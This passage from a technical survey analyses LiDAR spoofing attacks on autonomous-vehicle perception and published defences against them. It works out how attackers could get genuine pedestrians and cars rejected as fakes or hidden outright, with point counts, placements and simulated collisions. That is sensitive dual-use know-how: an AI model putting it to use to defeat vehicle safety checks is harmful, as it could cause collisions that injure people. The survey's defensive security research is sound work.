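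Objects within about 11 metres were affected much less. An invalidation attack needs the object detector to keep reporting the target, so it is most practical against nearby objects. The car also has the least time to recover if it wrongly judges these objects to be fake.

The two limits fit into one expression. If an object has N points and the detector needs at least m of them to report it, the number of false points that an attacker can usefully put in its shadow is at most

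min(B, N − m),

ignoring beams that pass beside the object. The 60-point fake pedestrians in *GhostBuster* suggest that 60 is a plausible m for a person. A pedestrian at 5 to 10 metres then has room for 455 − 60 = 395 false points. At 10 to 15 metres she has room for 207 − 60 = 147.

The published curves still rule out an attack on the more distant pedestrian if her shadow starts with no points in it, however many points the attacker can inject. They no longer rule out the same attack on the nearer pedestrian, because an attacker who can place 395 points has almost twice as many as Hau and colleagues tested.

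### The number of beams, and what denser sensors change

The VLP-16 measures 80 points per degree, according to Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, so a 10-degree sector holds 800 points. The old limit of 200 was a quarter of that. Sato's group later filled 98.5 percent of the positions in their sector, so better equipment could have added very few points within that angle.

This second ceiling is low for small objects. A pedestrian 8 metres from the sensor appears about 4 degrees wide and 12 degrees tall. On a VLP-16, that area contains about 21 columns and 6 rows of beams, or fewer than 130 points. An attacker therefore cannot put 200 points behind the pedestrian on this sensor, the one on which Sato's group had the best control.

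That does not make a VLP-16 safe. Shadow-Catcher learned its boundary from the 64-beam KITTI scanner, so the published limit does not carry over to other sensors. With 16 beams, the road behind a ghost would return far fewer points. A retrained classifier would then have the same difficulty as with distant ghosts, and real objects would be easier to invalidate.

Sato's measurements suggest that the number of points an attacker can inject grows partly with the sensor's density. If that number were fixed, Hau and colleagues would be right to expect denser sensors to help the defender. The attack injected about 133 points per degree into the VLP-32c, compared with 79 into the VLP-16, which has half as many beams. One false pulse affects every beam that is receiving at the time, so extra beams can produce extra false points without extra pulses. A denser sensor also puts more points on each pedestrian,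 which gives the attacker more points to move into the pedestrian's shadow.

Spoofing was hindered on the VLP-32c by beams that fire in pairs and on the Horizon by random timing, neither of which results from density itself. A limit stated as a share of the available beams, together with a placement error, would describe current attackers better than a number of points.

Hau and colleagues also conceded that if attackers matched the sensor's point density, "no defense would be viable". They were referring to ghosts with convincing shadows, but the concession can also apply to invalidation. If an attacker moves 395 of a pedestrian's 455 points to where those beams would have hit the road without her, the scan shows 60 points in the shape of a person with ordinary road behind them. A 60-point ghost on an empty road would produce the same scan. A check that uses only the positions of points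 in one scan must classify both the same way, so it either accepts the ghost or rejects the pedestrian.

This requires complete control of the beams that hit the pedestrian. Sato's group came close to that on the VLP-16 but fell far short on newer sensors. It also considers only the points' positions. In their indoor tests, Sato's group identified false points by brightness, with walls usually below 70 on a scale of 255 and false points above 200. They had used a strong laser partly to make the difference obvious, and a careful attacker could use a weaker one. But in the default mode, a false road point must still be brighter than the pedestrian's reflection, which may make it look too bright for a road.

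The concession is also too broad because a defence can act before the sensor produces any points. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) presents a sensor chip designed to measure distance using only echoes of its own laser. Its designers note that adaptive attacks still work against sensors with timing fingerprints, so they assume an attacker who may know how the defence works but cannot predict the sensor's random settings for each shot. If that assumption holds, an attacker cannot match the sensor's density however many pulses they send, and false points would not appear on the road ahead or in a pedestrian's shadow.

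## Later LiDAR defences and how real objects could fail them, 2021–2026

After Shadow-Catcher, researchers based LiDAR defences on other physical regularities. For example, real objects also appear in earlier frames, and nearby ones return many points. The designers concentrated on fake objects, so we have to infer how real ones could fail from the features each defence checks.

### Objects that move as predicted

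*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) describes 3D-TC2, a defence based on the fact that a real car was somewhere nearby a moment earlier. A neural network takes the previous 20 scans, about one second of driving, and predicts a map of the current scene from above. Each small cell of the map has a category, such as vehicle, pedestrian or background. 3D-TC2 lays the detector's boxes over the map and flags an object if the most common category in its box differs from the one the detector assigned. If a ghost appears in only one scan, it is absent from the earlier scans, so the network should predict background there.

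You et al. tested their defence, 3D-TC2, with two object detectors on 362 scans from nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings. They placed a ghost object about 8 metres ahead in each scan and allowed the attacker 200 points. 3D-TC2 caught 98 percent of ghost cars with both detectors. With one detector it caught 57 percent of ghost pedestrians and 95 percent of ghost cyclists, and with the other it caught 47 and 46 percent. They left attacks lasting several scans to future work and did not test an attack on genuine objects.

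Their measurements on ordinary traffic show how close genuine objects come to failing. Within 8 metres, and with the first detector, 85 percent of the cells in car boxes had the right category, compared with 56 percent for pedestrians and 1 percent for cyclists. On these averages a real pedestrian only just passes and a real cyclist fails without any attack. (It is hard to see how 3D-TC2 could then accept more than half of the ghost cyclists from the second detector.)

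False points in an object's shadow do not enter this calculation, so an attacker would have to change the box or the prediction. Enlarging the box would require attacking only one scan. If the added area contains only background cells, the box must cover about 69 percent more ground for a car, but only 12 percent more for a pedestrian, before the correct category loses its majority. Corrupting the prediction would require disturbing earlier scans, possibly many of the 20.

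### Shadows that reveal hidden objects

Hau and colleagues' 2022 method starts from the shadows, whereas their earlier one started from a detected box. The newer method divides a strip of road 10 metres wide and 30 metres long into 0.3-metre cells, groups the empty cells near the ground, and traces the laser beams from those cells back towards the sensor. Points on those paths that belong to no detected box count as an undetected obstacle.

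In 7,480 KITTI scenes, the method matched 98.4 percent of 10,426 labelled objects to a shadow. Hau and colleagues report a false positive rate of 11.9 percent, mostly from road dividers and traffic lights, which are real but have no label. The estimated distance was off by 1.8 metres on average. Each scene took 36.5 seconds to process, so the method in this form is too slow for a moving car.

This defence could restore a pedestrian whom another check had rejected, but not if an attacker caused the rejection by filling her shadow with points, because both checks rely on the shadow. One point is enough to make a cell count as occupied, so a shadow 12 metres long and 0.6 metres wide, with about 80 cells, would disappear after about 80 well-placed points. Hau and colleagues left this kind of attacker to future work.

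### Objects judged piece by piece

Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Exorcising "Wraith"* that attackers optimise a ghost as a whole and neglect its parts. They also used the relation between distance and point density. A real car close to the sensor returns many points, while a ghost made of 200 points is sparse at any distance. Because a simple density threshold would reject real cars that are partly hidden, they trained a neural network, the local objectness predictor (LOP), to learn the relation.

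LOP divides the scene into vertical columns one metre square. A network uses the positions, brightness and distance from the sensor of the points in each column to classify whether it contains part of a real object. The defence deletes a detected object if the share of columns classified as real, among those its box touches, is no higher than a set value, such as 0.5.

LOP removed at least 70 percent of forged cars in most tests against attackers who could inject up to 200 points. Xiao and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that optimised the forged car against the detector and LOP together. On one detector, LOP reduced the attack's success rate from 45 to 12.5 percent. They did not test an attack meant to make LOP remove a genuine object.

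They also do not report how many genuine objects LOP deletes by mistake. Average precision for cars on untampered scans rose by 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points, because LOP also removed some of the detectors' own false reports. For pedestrians and cyclists they give only precision, the share of reported objects that are real, and deleting real pedestrians does not necessarily lower it.

In the same tests, Shadow-Catcher at its published threshold of 0.2 cut average precision for cars on untampered scans from 72.3 to 50.6 percent. Xiao and colleagues describe only its anomaly score, so they probably ran the first stage alone. Hau's group never meant that stage to reject objects by itself. If so, the result shows how heavily Shadow-Catcher depends on its second stage.

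To invalidate an object under LOP, an attacker must change the verdict on at least half of the columns its box touches. A pedestrian's box touches one, two or four columns, depending on position, so changing one or two verdicts is enough. A car's box touches at least eight, so at least four verdicts must change. The obvious way to change a verdict is to thin the object out, since each false point placed behind it removes a genuine point from a column. To become as sparse as a 200-point ghost, a car with 2,040 points would have to lose 1,840 of them, while a pedestrian with 455 would have to lose only 255. Even that might not be enough, because LOP was trained on partly hidden objects and so tolerates some sparseness.

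LOP checks each scan separately, so how long an attack must last depends on the software that tracks objects from scan to scan. Xiao and colleagues cite a tracker that drops an object only after two seconds of consecutive misses (60 frames at 30 frames per second). They put the chance that LOP misses a distant object in several consecutive frames below 0.1 percent, and conclude that occasional wrong deletions do little harm. That estimate is reasonable for accidental misses but not for an attack, because an attacker repeats the same change in every scan and the misses are no longer random.

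An additional experiment in the LOP paper comes close to testing invalidation, though that was not its purpose. The paper describes an attacker who adds points around a real pedestrian until the detector reports a vehicle, and it counts LOP's deletion of that vehicle as a success for the defence. On one detector, LOP reduced these attacks' success rate from 13.4 percent to between 3.4 and 5.5 percent. The experiment used copied pedestrians inserted into the scans. On a road, the deleted box would contain a real person, and the car would fail to detect her unless the detector also reported her separately.

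### Points without a history

*ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023) does not use bounding boxes, which often fit small objects badly. It estimates how each point moved between scans and shifts the points from the previous ten scans (one second of data) to where they should be now. It then merges these with the new scan and clusters all the points with DBSCAN. ADoPT treats a cluster as genuine if it contains at least one old point, and as a possible attack if it contains only new ones.

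| Test on nuScenes | Attacked scans flagged | Untampered scans flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ghosts of up to 200 points | 95.2–98.3% | 4.5% |
| Ghost cars of up to 64 points | 85.4% | 9.3% |

These rates are per scan rather than per object, so at ten scans a second, 4.5 percent means a false alarm about every two seconds. Cho and colleagues also tuned the clustering separately for the two tests, with a minimum of 17 points per cluster in one and 9 in the other, which would not be possible on the road, where the type of attack is not known in advance. Even so, ADoPT did much better than its predecessors. In the first test, 3D-TC2 flagged about 20 percent of untampered scans. CARLO flagged 47 percent of untampered scans and 48 to 49 percent of attacked ones, which is about the same as guessing. ADoPT's main practical weakness is a delay of 2.1 seconds.

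Cho and colleagues tested only ghosts that appear in one scan, and no attacks on genuine objects, but their failure cases suggest that the defence resists invalidation. When a ghost stood next to a real car, the two merged into one cluster, and the car's old points made the ghost pass as real too. For the same reason, an attacker cannot make a real pedestrian look fake by adding points around her.

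The attacker could also move her points far enough from her expected position that they form a separate cluster. This takes one scan, but nearly all of her points must be displaced together. Alternatively, the attacker could hide her in all ten earlier scans and then stop. When she reappears, ADoPT flags her because she is missing from those scans, even though the current scan is unaltered.

A check across time makes the attack harder because the attacker must succeed in several scans in a row. If an attacker can hide a person in 90 percent of scans, with each scan independent of the others, the chance of hiding her in ten consecutive scans is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent. For 20 scans it is 12 percent. Cho and colleagues found almost the same accuracy with any history from 2 to 15 scans, so a designer who wanted a faster system might choose two. The system would still detect ghost objects almost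 as well, but the attacker's chance of hiding a person would rise to 81 percent.

Hiding a pedestrian for ten scans gains the attacker only one false flag, because her reappearance gives her a history for the next scan. The attack would become much more effective under an extension that Cho and colleagues propose for ghosts that last several scans, which deletes flagged points immediately so that a ghost never builds up a history. A wrongly flagged pedestrian's points would be deleted too, so she would again have no history in the next scan, and ADoPT could go on rejecting her with no further attack. The same might happen, even without an attack, to a child who steps out from behind a van.

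If the defence keeps flagged points in its history, a ghost only has to last a scan or two to count as real. If it deletes them, one mistake can become permanent. This difficulty follows from the proposal and seems hard to avoid, though nobody has tested it. Checks of a single scan do not have this problem because they do not depend on their own earlier results.

### Forged shadows and a minimum number of points

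*Invisible but Detected* (Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) presented Shadow Hack, an attack that needs no laser. The attacker lays flat material on the road that returns almost no light to the sensor. The point cloud then has a hole where road should be, much like the shadow of a car, and some detectors report a car there.

The cause is the training data. KITTI's annotators used camera images to help label objects and included hidden ones, so 332 of the 28,242 labelled cars have no LiDAR points and about 10 percent have ten or fewer. A detector trained on these labels can learn that a suitable gap in the point cloud is evidence of a car.

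Of the materials tested, a mirrored sheet worked best, removing on average 96.5 to 99.8 percent of the points across five sensors. In simulation, the detector PointPillars reported a nonexistent car in every scan at distances of 11 to 21 metres. Kobayashi and colleagues then laid a sheet on a real road and recorded 50 scans at each of five distances:

| Detector | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m | 25 m |
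|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 0% | 100% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| SECOND-IoU | 0% | 98% | 0% | 12% | 0% |

The attack never worked on PointRCNN, which builds its detections from individual points, or on PointPillars models trained on two other data sets that label an object only if it has points. Water droplets also spoil the sheet.

Shadow Hack shows that an attacker can easily create empty regions, rather than fill them, and that Shadow-Catcher accepts such regions as signs of real objects. An empty region cannot make a real object fail that check, so the danger to real objects comes from the fix for this weakness.

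That remedy, BBValidator, counts the points in each detected box and deletes the box if the count is below a threshold. It can leave out a thin layer at the bottom of the box to exclude the road. A threshold of 19 points stopped the attack in all 111 scans tested, and 8 was enough when the lowest 5 centimetres were left out. Average precision on untampered KITTI scans changed by less than 0.02 percentage points at every setting. Kobayashi and colleagues note that high thresholds sometimes removed real vehicles from the LiDAR results, though the camera still detected them. They did not test an attack on real objects.

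At a threshold of 19 points, an attacker must remove at least N − 18 points to make an object with N points in its box fail. That is 12 points for a sparse car with 30, and 387 for KITTI's average car at 15 to 20 metres, which has 405. Adding points inside the box only helps the object pass, so the attacker has to remove points instead.

Ordinarily, a detector would miss the car before it had lost that many returns. But detectors vulnerable to Shadow Hack can report a car from its shadow alone. If an attacker suppressed a real car's returns and left its shadow intact, such a detector might still correctly report the car, and BBValidator would then delete it.

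### Which designers attacked genuine objects

The newest of these defences, *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026), deals with roadside mirrors, which reflect the sensor's own beams and so create a phantom object from genuine measurements. It detects large flat surfaces and removes points that appear to lie behind them, since a mirror is opaque and no direct measurement can come from there. The phantom also gives a weaker return than the object it copies, because the light reflects off the mirror twice. If the mirror reflects a fraction ρ of the light, the return has ρ² of its normal strength, or 64 percent for a mirror that reflects 80 percent.

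On nine real recordings, MirrorGuard removed 96.3 percent of the phantom's points and left 99.99 percent of the 22.9 million other points untouched. The other 0.01 percent is still about 2,300 points, and we can't tell from the percentage whether they were scattered or came from a few objects. To get a real object removed, an attacker would need a surface whose estimated outline extends past its true edge, so that a dark object just beside the surface seemed to be behind it. Bouferroum and colleagues consider an adaptive attacker who knows every parameter, but they assume this attacker wants to keep phantoms in the scan.

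| Defence | What it checks | Fakes caught | Result on genuine data | Attack on genuine objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO, 2020 | solid objects block light | 94.5% | at least 99.5% of flags correct | not tested |
| Shadow-Catcher, 2020–2021 | shadows are nearly empty | 94% | 6.9% of objects flagged | calculated for empty shadows, up to 200 points |
| 3D-TC2, 2021 | objects move as predicted | 98% of cars | 16–21% of scans flagged, in ADoPT's tests | not tested |
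| Shadow search, 2022 | shadows have a cause | does not look for fakes | 98.4% of objects matched | assumes intact shadows |
| LOP, 2023 | parts look real at their distance | usually at least 70% of cars | no rate for wrongly deleted objects | not tested |
| ADoPT, 2023 | points have a past | 85–98% | 4.5–9.3% of scans flagged | not tested |
| BBValidator, 2025 | objects return some points | 100% of 111 scans | average precision almost unchanged | not tested |
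| MirrorGuard, 2026 | nothing is visible through a mirror | 96.3% of phantom points | 99.99% of other points kept | outside its threat model |

The percentages cannot be used to rank the defences because they come from different data and count different things. The last column is easier to compare. Of the papers in the table, only the Shadow-Catcher paper works out how many points it takes to get a real object rejected. Having that number is not a fair reason to treat Shadow-Catcher as the weakest of these defences.

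### Rain

The tests above mostly took place in dry conditions. Capraru, Lupu and colleagues, in *Leveraging Adverse Weather for Enhanced LiDAR Spoofing in Autonomous Driving*, argue that rain weakens almost all these checks and lets attackers succeed with fewer points. They model the strength of a return from distance z as

P(z) = (ρ/z²) · exp(−2aRᵇz),

where ρ is now the reflectivity of the target, R is the rainfall in millimetres per hour, and a = 0.01 and b = 0.6 are constants fitted to LiDAR data. With z in metres, rain of 5 millimetres per hour leaves about 35 percent of the dry-weather signal at 20 metres, and rain of 30 millimetres leaves about 5 percent.

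The road surface matters more than the falling rain. A film of water reflects the laser light away from the sensor. In heavy rain, the number of ground points beyond 12 metres fell by more than 90 percent. CARLO and Shadow-Catcher detect a ghost by the road still visible behind it, so both treat a ghost on a wet road as solid. Capraru and colleagues report that CARLO's penetration ratio was usually zero for ghosts of up to 20 points. Checks across time also become less reliable because the number of points on an object fluctuates. A ghost car at 13 metres had between 50 and 100 points as the rainfall varied from 40 to 10 millimetres per hour. A designer must either tolerate such changes, which lets ghosts through, or accept more false alarms.

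Capraru and colleagues' evidence that attackers need fewer points in rain is weaker. Ghost cars needed only 10 to 20 well-placed points in rain, but in their simulation 20 were also enough in clear weather. Attacks with 2 points worked only at 20 to 24 metres, and they succeeded just 20 percent of the time in heavy rain with a 16-beam sensor. The team did not run the defences in this simulation because it does not model wet roads.

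They considered ghosts and hidden objects but not invalidation. The effect of rain on invalidation depends on the check. Wet roads alone do not bring a real object closer to Shadow-Catcher's ghost region, but extending that region to catch ghosts on wet roads would make real objects easier to invalidate, as would extending it to catch distant ghosts.

In the simulation, a real car 20 to 24 metres from the 16-beam sensor had 37 to 46 points in clear weather, so an attacker would have to remove at least 19 to get it below a BBValidator threshold of 19. In rain of 15 millimetres per hour, the car had 7 to 24 points, and the detector still found it in 80 percent of scans. BBValidator would delete some of those detected cars with no attacker present.

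## What a false flag costs, and whether hiding the object is easier

A flag does no harm until the car acts on it. CARLO, LOP and BBValidator delete the objects they reject. Hau and colleagues suggest milder uses for Shadow-Catcher, which could give "hints" to passengers, operators or other software, or help investigators after an incident. The response to a flag matters as much as the accuracy of the check, because it determines what an attacker can gain from a false one.

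### Four ways to respond to a flag

| Response | Flag on a real pedestrian | Flag on a ghost | Attack it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the object | the car may hit her | the car drives on | invalidation |
| Keep it and warn someone | the car stops for her | the car brakes for nothing | ghosts |
| Slow down | the car approaches her slowly | the car slows for nothing | anything that raises a flag |
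| Ask another sensor | the car keeps her if the other sensor detects her | the car deletes the ghost if the other sensor finds nothing | an attack on both sensors |

Deletion is the only response that turns a false flag directly into a possible collision, and one experiment shows real objects being deleted this way. In *You Can't See Me*, Cao and colleagues hid KITTI pedestrians and cars from the detector PointPillars by erasing all points within a sector of the scan. Hiding a pedestrian from PointPillars alone took a sector 3.34 degrees wide on average, but 2.7 degrees was enough with CARLO running. For vehicles, the width fell from 8.77 to 7.98 degrees. When only a few points were left, PointPillars sometimes still reported the object, and CARLO then deleted it as a fake. This is the nearest thing to a measured invalidation attack on CARLO, but the team was trying to hide objects, not to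 get them rejected, and had set CARLO's threshold to zero, so the effect may differ at the original setting.

If a car keeps a flagged object and issues a warning, an attacker has no reason to make real objects look fake. But the car also brakes for every fake object, so it drives as if it had no defence. The warnings might help an operator, unless false ones are so common that the operator ignores them, as happened with network alarms.

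Slowing down is a compromise, and Sato, Suzuki and colleagues recommend it as a simple fail-safe in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), since human drivers get the same advice for uncertain situations. They give the braking distance at 60 km/h as 20 metres. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so at 30 km/h it would be about 5 metres. But any flag now affects the car, including one from Shadow-Catcher's first stage, which a single false point behind a parked car can trigger. If the car stops completely for every such flag, an attacker can block a road with very little effort.

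Checking a flagged object against a camera or radar works well if the car deletes the object only when the other sensor finds nothing either. Many systems combine their sensors differently, though. Cao and colleagues tested three camera-LiDAR systems by erasing a 4-degree sector of the LiDAR scan and leaving the camera images untouched. The share of pedestrians detected fell from 73 to 4 percent in one system, from 80 to 4 in another and from 63 to 4 in the third. The third, from the open-source driving software Autoware, required the two sensors' detections to overlap by at least half, so losing the LiDAR detection cancelled the camera's as well. A system that accepts an object from either sensor avoids this problem but also accepts more ghost objects.

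### How often a flag is right

Deleting flagged objects would be reasonable if nearly all of them were ghosts. Whether they are depends on how common ghosts are as well as on the check. If π is the share of detected objects that are ghosts, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate, then

P(ghost | flag) = TPR × π / [TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)].

Suppose one detected object in 10,000 is a ghost. This figure is invented, and the true one is probably much lower on an ordinary street. Shadow-Catcher's first stage flags a ghost with probability 0.94 and a genuine object with probability 0.069. Out of 10,000 objects, it would therefore usually flag the one ghost, along with about 690 genuine objects. Only about one flag in 735 would be correct.

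Catching every ghost would hardly change this number. To make half the flags right, the false positive rate would have to drop from 0.069 to about 0.00009, or one wrongly flagged object in roughly 10,600 genuine ones. Overlooking this effect is called the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) applied it to network security and argued that a detector's usefulness depends mainly on how well it suppresses false alarms. The effect also applies to CARLO, because the precision of at least 99.5 percent that Sun and colleagues measured holds only for the share of ghosts in their test data.

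The base rate varies by location. Near an attacker's device, one detected object in five might be a ghost, and then 77 percent of flags would be correct. But an attacker there might be invalidating real objects instead, and the ordinary false positive rate doesn't apply to an object under that attack. If attackers create ghosts and invalidate real objects equally often, and both attacks nearly always raise a flag, the flag doesn't help distinguish a ghost from a real pedestrian.

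Shadow-Catcher's second stage should remove many of the false flags, but we can't tell how many from its overall accuracy of about 96 percent. If it let through 4 percent of them, the combined false positive rate would be 0.0028, and about 3 percent of the final flags would be right.

The 4 percent error rate mixes errors on ghosts with errors on genuine objects, and only errors on genuine objects belong in the multiplication. The published scores allow a rough separation. Hau and colleagues report an F1 score, which combines precision with the true positive rate, of 0.918. If ghosts were as common in the test set as in the whole data set, about 16 of the 19 errors were genuine shadows labelled as ghosts. That is nearly 4 percent of the genuine shadows, so the original figure happens to be about right.

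The more serious problem is that the classifier's test apparently drew on all 2,202 genuine shadows, not just those the first stage had flagged. Most of them contained no clusters and were easy to classify, but in use the second stage receives only the flagged shadows, which are more cluttered. In the worst case, the first stage flags every genuine object that the second stage misclassifies. The combined false positive rate would then be nearly 0.04 instead of 0.0028, and only about 0.2 percent of the final flags would be correct. The true share of correct flags is probably closer to 0.2 percent than to 3 percent, because clutter in the shadow causes errors in both stages.

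### When deleting a flagged object is worth the risk

Let p be the probability that a flagged object is a ghost. Let C_hit be the expected cost of deleting a real object and C_brake the expected cost of keeping a ghost. Deleting is the better choice only if

p × C_brake > (1 − p) × C_hit, or equivalently p / (1 − p) > C_hit / C_brake.

With p at 0.14 percent, the left side of the second inequality is about 1/734, so deletion makes sense only if braking for a ghost does more than 734 times as much harm as deleting a real object. It is far more plausible that deleting a real object does more harm. If it does 1,000 times as much, p must exceed 99.9 percent before deletion makes sense. When one object in 10,000 is a ghost, reaching that threshold requires a false positive rate of about one in ten million.

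C_brake and C_hit both depend on the situation. Hard braking can injure passengers or cause a rear-end crash, so C_brake is higher in dense traffic. C_hit may be close to zero if the deletion lasts only one scan and the tracking software retains the object from earlier scans.

Adding the option of slowing down changes the picture. Take invented costs of 10 for braking hard for a ghost, 1 for slowing down, and 10,000 for deleting a real object, and assume that slowing down prevents both kinds of harm. The expected costs are 10p for keeping the object, 1 for slowing down and 10,000 × (1 − p) for deleting it:

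| Probability that the flagged object is a ghost | Cheapest response |
|---|---|
| below 10% | keep it and drive as usual |
| 10% to 99.99% | slow down |
| above 99.99% | delete it |

A single flag from Shadow-Catcher is far too weak to justify anything but the first row. Several independent signs of a ghost might justify slowing down. A car that followed this rule would almost never delete an object because of one check, so an invalidation attack would achieve little against it.

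### Hiding the object instead

An attacker who wants a car to hit something can also try to hide the obstacle from the detector. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, 2026) notes that researchers regard hiding objects as more dangerous than creating ghosts, because it is more likely to cause a fatal collision.

Early removal attacks, such as those Hau, Co and colleagues simulated in 2021, needed no more than the 200 points available to Shadow-Catcher's attacker, but they worked much less well on nearby objects.

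Later attacks remove thousands of points. The physical removal attack of Cao and colleagues creates strong false returns very close to the sensor, which keeps them instead of the genuine returns. The sensor or the driving software then discards the false returns because they are closer than the minimum accepted distance, so neither the false points nor the real ones reach the detector. In simulations with 100 pedestrians and 100 vehicles, removing the points in a sector 2 or 3 degrees wide was enough to hide a pedestrian from two detectors, even though erasing all of a pedestrian's points took 8 degrees.

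In another test, with a car moving at about 5 km/h towards a traffic cone, the attack removed at least 90 percent of the cone's points in 92.7 percent of cases and all of them in 83.6 percent. These success rates are high, but the target was small and the car was very slow.

This method depends on knowing when the sensor fires, which random timing prevents. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato et al.) introduced high-frequency removal, which sends pulses more often than the sensor does, so that some arrive during every measurement. The object's points then scatter to random distances. In a real test, the attack hid five cars from a detector for more than ten seconds.

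They then simulated a car driving at 40 km/h towards a stationary one, using Baidu's Apollo software and the removal rates they had measured on real sensors. The table gives the number of collisions in ten trials, depending on how far away the car was when the attack began:

| Sensor | 10 m | 15 m | 18 m or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| VLP-32c | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Helios | 0 | 6 | 10 |
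| XT32, with pulse fingerprinting | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Helios's random timing did not prevent the collisions. Pulse fingerprinting prevented all of them, but Sato and colleagues weakened this result in 2025 with an adaptive version of the attack. They removed 96 percent of the points in a 20-degree sector of the XT32's scan, and hid a parked car 12 metres away for 15 seconds with a success rate of 98 percent. If the test were repeated with the new attack, the values in the last row would probably no longer be zero.

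In a test by the same team, a person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof past a pedestrian at up to 60 km/h, and the attack began about 110 metres away. At 60 km/h, high-frequency removal succeeded at least 96 percent of the time on a sensor without fingerprinting until the car was 20 metres from the pedestrian, too close to stop in time.

The adaptive attack, tested on a sensor with fingerprinting, is harder to judge. At 60 km/h it always succeeded beyond 40 metres, but only half the time between 20 and 30 metres. Without an attack, the detector found the pedestrian in 49 percent of cases at 20 to 30 metres, so the attack had no visible effect in that range.

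In the most direct test, a small vehicle driven by Autoware stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car when there was no attack, but ran into it at 5 km/h under attack. The same vehicle, driving at 15 km/h, stopped in front of a ghost wall and stayed there as long as the attack lasted.

The problem persists in recent detectors. In the *ATLAS* simulations by Zhang and colleagues, removal attacks succeeded 50 to 100 percent of the time against nine detectors, while attempts to create a ghost succeeded 7 to 54 percent of the time. The removal figures may be a little high because a car counted as hidden unless a reported box overlapped its true position by at least 70 percent. Detectors that better resisted removal tended to be more vulnerable to ghosts.

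### Which route an attacker would choose

| | Removal | Invalidation of Shadow-Catcher |
|---|---|---|
| Points to change | most of the object's points | more than 200 if the shadow is empty |
| Placement | anywhere away from the object | in clusters, close to the ground behind the object |
| Knowledge | the sensor's type or timing, or neither | the sensor's timing and the defence's features and boundary |
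| Defence on the car | not needed | needed, and the car must delete flagged objects |
| Traces | an empty sector or random noise | a normal-looking object with clutter behind it |
| Best evidence | collision of a real automated vehicle | calculations on recorded data |

Removal is easier on most of these counts, so a rational attacker using today's methods would usually choose it over invalidation. An attacker who can move more than 200 of a nearby pedestrian's 455 points into chosen clusters can probably also displace nearly all of them, since displacing a point takes less control than placing it. Removal also works on cars without an anomaly-based defence, and Shadow-Catcher is a research prototype of 1,200 lines of Python.

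Removal attacks are also becoming more efficient. You et al. attacked only the parts of an object that matter most to a detector. For cars 5 to 8 metres away, disturbing 30 one-degree sectors made PointPillars miss every car, compared with 50 when the sectors were chosen at random. The attack was simulated, and the attacker had to be able to query a detector.

Invalidating an object takes fewer points than hiding it when the target is large and close. Sato and colleagues estimate that an attacker has to remove at least 95 percent of an object's points to deceive their detector completely. KITTI's average car at 5 to 10 metres has 2,040 points, so the attacker would have to remove about 1,940. Invalidating the same car might take only a few hundred, though the published curves do not give the exact number. The difference would matter to an attacker whose equipment or target sensor limits the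 number of false points, but much less to one who can change thousands.

A stronger reason to take invalidation seriously is that defenders can monitor for removal. The physical removal attack leaves a sector of the scan with no points. Cao and colleagues built a check that reports any gap wider than one degree. It caught all 3,000 simulated attacks and all 611 recorded ones, and gave no alarm on 99.98 percent of 7,480 ordinary KITTI scenes. At ten scans per second, the remaining 0.02 percent would produce a false alarm about every eight minutes. High-frequency removal leaves random noise instead of a gap. Sato's group suggests checking for that noise but did not test the idea.

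Neither check is designed to detect an invalidation attack, which leaves points in every direction and need not scatter them at random. The car's log would list the real object as a ghost that the defence had caught, so investigators might at first conclude that the defence had worked.

A sensor that resists removal attacks may still allow invalidation if the car reacts to weak evidence. Under the original high-frequency attack, the XT32 accepted too few false points to cause any simulated collisions, but those few could trigger Shadow-Catcher's first stage. A car that deleted objects on that evidence alone would be vulnerable even to an attacker who could not hide a pedestrian.

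A validation check can also undo the protection that a detector gets from combining several scans. In the *ATLAS* tests, an attack erased 98 percent of the points in a 40-degree sector, yet a detector that combines four scans missed only about 47 percent of its targets in the first attacked scan. It missed about 90 percent after four attacked scans. In that first scan, a car that normally returns 405 points would have about eight left, and BBValidator with a threshold of 19 would delete it unless the check made an exception for objects seen clearly in earlier scans.

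## Attacks that make normal inputs look abnormal in other detectors, 2019–2026

LiDAR researchers have rarely tested attacks that make a detector reject a real object. Researchers have tested similar attacks more often on other detectors, and the results mostly favor the attacker. The inputs range from photographs to card payments and chatbot requests, so the limits on the attacker also take different forms.

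### Ordinary photographs rejected as unfamiliar

An image classifier trained on ten kinds of object gives one of its ten labels to every image, even a handwritten digit. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector tries to prevent this by rejecting images unlike those in the training data. A genuine input is then any image from the same source as the training images. One common feature is the entropy of the classifier's answer,

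H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability the classifier gives to class i. H is 0 when one class gets all the probability and ln 10, or about 2.3, when all ten get the same. The detector flags images with high entropy.

Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, define an attack on a genuine image x as a search for changes δ such that

g(x + δ) > τ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i,

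where g is the detector's score and τ its threshold. This is an invalidation attack with a perturbation budget, which lets the attacker alter every value but none by more than ε. In their experiments ε was 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, and the attacker knew the whole network. The ordinary images came from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and the unfamiliar ones from six other sets. The table averages the results over those six:

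| Training method | Images it tries to protect | AUC without attack | AUC, ordinary images attacked | AUC, unfamiliar images attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | none | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| ATOM | unfamiliar | 0.97 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| ALOE | both | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| ATD | both | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| HALO | both | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

An AUC of 0.5 would be guessing. At 0.03, the detector ranks the two kinds almost exactly backwards.

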